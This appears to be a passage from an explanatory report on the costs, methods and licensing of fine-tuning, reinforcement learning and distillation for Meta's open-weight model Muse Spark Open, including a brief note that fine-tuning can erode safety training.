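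LoRA saves little computation compared with full fine-tuning. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, full fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, and LoRA would take somewhat fewer because it skips the gradients for frozen weights. If an H200 runs at a fifth of its peak speed, full fine-tuning takes 35 GPU-hours, or about $105 at $3 an hour. The cost is about the same whether eight GPUs do the work in four and a half hours or 128 do it in 16 minutes.

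The big difference is the cost of mistakes. Few teams get a training run of this size right the first time. A week of debugging a run that keeps crashing costs about $4,000 in rent with eight GPUs and $65,000 with 128.

Adapters are also easy to store. At 16 bits per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter adapter is a 2 GB file, so a company could keep one for its lawyers and another for its programmers, and load either onto the same copy of the model. LoRA is usually enough to teach a format, a tone or a narrow skill. The bank with its own programming language might need full fine-tuning, but LoRA is worth trying first.

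Either method can weaken the model's safety training by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng, Xie et al., 2023) found that even harmless training data made models more willing to follow harmful requests. A company that tunes Muse Spark Open should therefore retest the model's refusals rather than rely on Meta's results.

### Reinforcement learning

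Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore suits tasks where success is easy to check but hard to demonstrate, such as making slow software faster.

Patronus AI used it to teach GLM-5.2 to play the first level of a Super Mario game. The score was the distance Mario traveled, minus a penalty for time, plus a bonus for reaching the flag. The model made 16 attempts from each prompt, and the training program compared them. If most attempts ended at the first pit and one got past it, the program made the choices in that attempt more likely. Patronus AI did supervised fine-tuning first, as is usual, because the program has nothing to reinforce if the model never gets past the pit.

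The program repeats this loop many times. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training very large models, calls the first stage a rollout. In a rollout, the model works through a task over many turns. Each session has its own isolated environment, so a coding agent can break things in one session without affecting the others.

Rollouts need their own copy of the model. For full fine-tuning of Muse Spark Open, a BF16 copy would add at least 12 H200s to the 93, not counting memory for the conversations. Rollouts also generate a lot of text. At 50,000 tokens per attempt, 16 attempts at each of 1,000 coding tasks would produce 800 million tokens. A host would charge $3,400 to generate them, but ordinary hosted access wouldn't work because the attempts have to come from the latest version of the weights, and the host serves Meta's original weights.

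Developers have used reinforcement learning on a model of similar size. RadixArk's paper on the same system, also titled *Miles v0.1* (2026), includes a run in which GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion total and 40 billion active parameters, practiced coding tasks in a terminal. The run was asynchronous, so some GPUs kept generating attempts while others updated the weights. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on Muse Spark Open is feasible, though not cheap, for a well-funded team.

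### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model on Muse Spark Open's outputs and leaves Muse Spark Open itself unchanged. Suppose a software company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions on an ordinary computer. It could use Muse Spark Open to generate 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, then train an 8-billion-parameter model on them. A host would charge $850 to generate the answers. Full fine-tuning of the small model takes 128 GB of GPU memory plus activations, so two H200s should be enough.

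The small model would copy the large one's mistakes, and it would be much worse at anything the answers didn't cover. That may not matter to a company that needs one job done cheaply.

People who run the weights themselves can also train the small model on the large model's word probabilities. When Muse Spark Open writes "refund", it may have given that word a 70% chance and "credit" 25%. Training on those percentages teaches the small model that "credit" was also reasonable, which the finished text doesn't show. In on-policy distillation, another approach, the small model writes the answers and the large one grades them token by token. Meta made Glimmer by distillation, so it evidently thinks the technique works on this model family.

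### Tools and hosted services

PyTorch announced support for Muse Spark Open in TorchTitan, its training library, on the day of the release. It added a model definition, the code that specifies how the model's layers fit together. This saves developers a lot of work. If they wrote their own definition, a small error could ruin a training run without any obvious sign. TorchTitan handles LoRA, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations.

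Tools built on TorchTitan don't always support everything a large model needs. verl's *TorchTitan Backend*, the documentation for a reinforcement learning library, warns that the library can't yet use TorchTitan for pipeline parallelism, which splits a model into groups of layers, though it can split a model in other ways, including by expert. The documentation's basic example trains a model with 0.6 billion parameters on four GPUs. Muse Spark Open is more than 1,300 times as large, so a team that scales up from that example will probably run into problems.

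Companies that don't want to manage the GPUs can pay someone else to do it. Fireworks AI offers full fine-tuning, in preview, of models as large as Kimi K2.5. According to the research firm Verdantix, Together AI's service covers LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for models with more than 100 billion parameters. Both companies already host Muse Spark Open, so they could plausibly tune it, but neither appears to advertise this or list a price. A customer should ask whether they can download the tuned weights, because otherwise they will have to repeat the tuning if they change hosts.

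### What Meta kept back

Meta released no smaller sizes of the model, as Digital Matters points out. Meta also withheld the base model it used to make Muse Spark Open and, apparently, the training data.

The missing base model matters most to people who want to shape a model's behavior from the beginning. Meta has already trained Muse Spark Open to reason before it answers, to use tools in a certain way and to refuse some requests. A company that wants different behavior has to override that training with its own. Researchers also can't compare the model before and after its safety training, which would be the most direct way to see what that training changed.

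Meta has an obvious commercial reason to withhold the base model. PyTorch says Muse Spark Open shares it with Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta sells only through an API. Anyone with the base model could try to build a rival to 1.3 from the same starting point. The shared base is also encouraging for people who want to tune the open model, because it means Meta got from 1.2 to 1.3 through later training alone, though with resources that few others have.

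A model fine-tuned only on insurance claims may get worse at other tasks, such as programming. The standard remedy is to mix some of the original training data into the new examples, but users of Muse Spark Open don't have that data and have to guess at a substitute.

The missing training data also limits outside research. PyTorch says the model learned from real developer workflows, such as long debugging sessions, but researchers can't search those for the answers to a coding benchmark. If the model does well on the benchmark, they can't rule out that it saw the answers in training.

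### What the license says about adapted models

A hospital is almost certainly allowed to fine-tune Muse Spark Open to write discharge letters and keep the tuned model private. Meta encourages tuning, and Riley reports no fee for it. The harder questions are about sharing an adapted model, selling access to it or training another model on its outputs.

#### Sharing

The clearest example of sharing a derivative model is Unsloth's converted copy. It is a derivative because Unsloth made it by storing Meta's weights in fewer bits. Unsloth published it under its own account but kept Meta's license tag and "Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B" in the name.

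Meta's apparent acceptance of this quantized copy is only weak evidence that it would accept fine-tuned versions, because fine-tuning is meant to change the model's behavior, while quantization is meant to preserve it. Meta may be willing to accept smaller copies of its model but much less willing to accept a version that helps people write malware.

NVIDIA's Open Model License lets people share derivative models, with or without further changes, if they meet its conditions. Anyone who shares the original model must include the license and a short notice in a text file. The Muse license may have similar terms, but a developer should read the relevant clause before publishing anything.

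Until then, the safest choice is to keep Meta's license, as Unsloth did. A developer who released a fine-tuned version under Apache 2.0 would be telling others they could use it for anything, including the military work that Meta reportedly forbids, and developers can't grant rights they don't have.

It is less clear whether an adapter counts as a derivative model. A 2 GB LoRA file contains none of Meta's weights, so its maker could argue that it is an independent work. But it is useless without Muse Spark Open, and a license can define derivative models broadly enough to include it. Either way, people who download the adapter will need Meta's weights and therefore Meta's license, even if the adapter is released under a different one.

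#### Names

Meta's recent Llama licenses required the names of published derivatives to start with "Llama". If the Muse license has a similar rule, a medical version might have to be called something like "Muse Spark Open Cardio". If it has no such rule, that name could lead customers to think Meta made the product, and Meta could object under trademark law. A name like "Cardio 1, based on Muse Spark Open" avoids the confusion but might break a Llama-style rule. Checking the license before choosing a name takes a minute and can avoid having to reprint brochures.

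#### Selling access

A host with $50 million in revenue that fine-tunes the model for lawyers and sells API access to the new version should assume that it needs Meta's agreement, just as it would for the original. Otherwise any large host could avoid the revenue threshold by training the model on a few hundred examples and renaming it, a loophole Meta's lawyers probably anticipated.

The attribution notice and the banned uses also apply to a tuned model, which still consists almost entirely of Meta's work. With LoRA, the original weights don't change at all.

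#### Training other models on the outputs

Suppose a university wants to use Muse Spark Open to write 50,000 worked physics problems, train a small model on them, and release that model under Apache 2.0. The small model would contain none of Meta's weights, so it wouldn't be a derivative in the usual sense. Whether the university can do this depends on the license's rule on outputs, which is unreported.

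Meta's past practice doesn't settle the question. Its Llama licenses first banned this kind of training and later allowed it, and Meta didn't need its own permission to train Glimmer on its model's outputs.

The university could ask Meta, or it could use a teacher model with clearer terms. Glimmer's license puts no conditions on outputs, and Glimmer may be good enough at physics problems. If the university uses Muse Spark Open through a host, it should also check the host's terms on outputs.

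### Published versions

Unsloth's copy is the most visible derivative so far. There appear to be no well-known fine-tuned versions, though someone could easily have uploaded one unnoticed. A model's Hugging Face page usually counts the fine-tuned versions, adapters and quantized copies that other users have published. The count misses versions whose uploaders don't name the original model and those that companies keep private.

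A low number wouldn't be surprising. Hobbyists produced thousands of versions of the smaller Llama models, many of them on a single gaming GPU, but even LoRA fine-tuning of Muse Spark Open requires a server that rents for $24 an hour. Most organizations that can afford to experiment at that price are companies, and a bank that has trained the model on its private programming language, for example, has no reason to publish the result.
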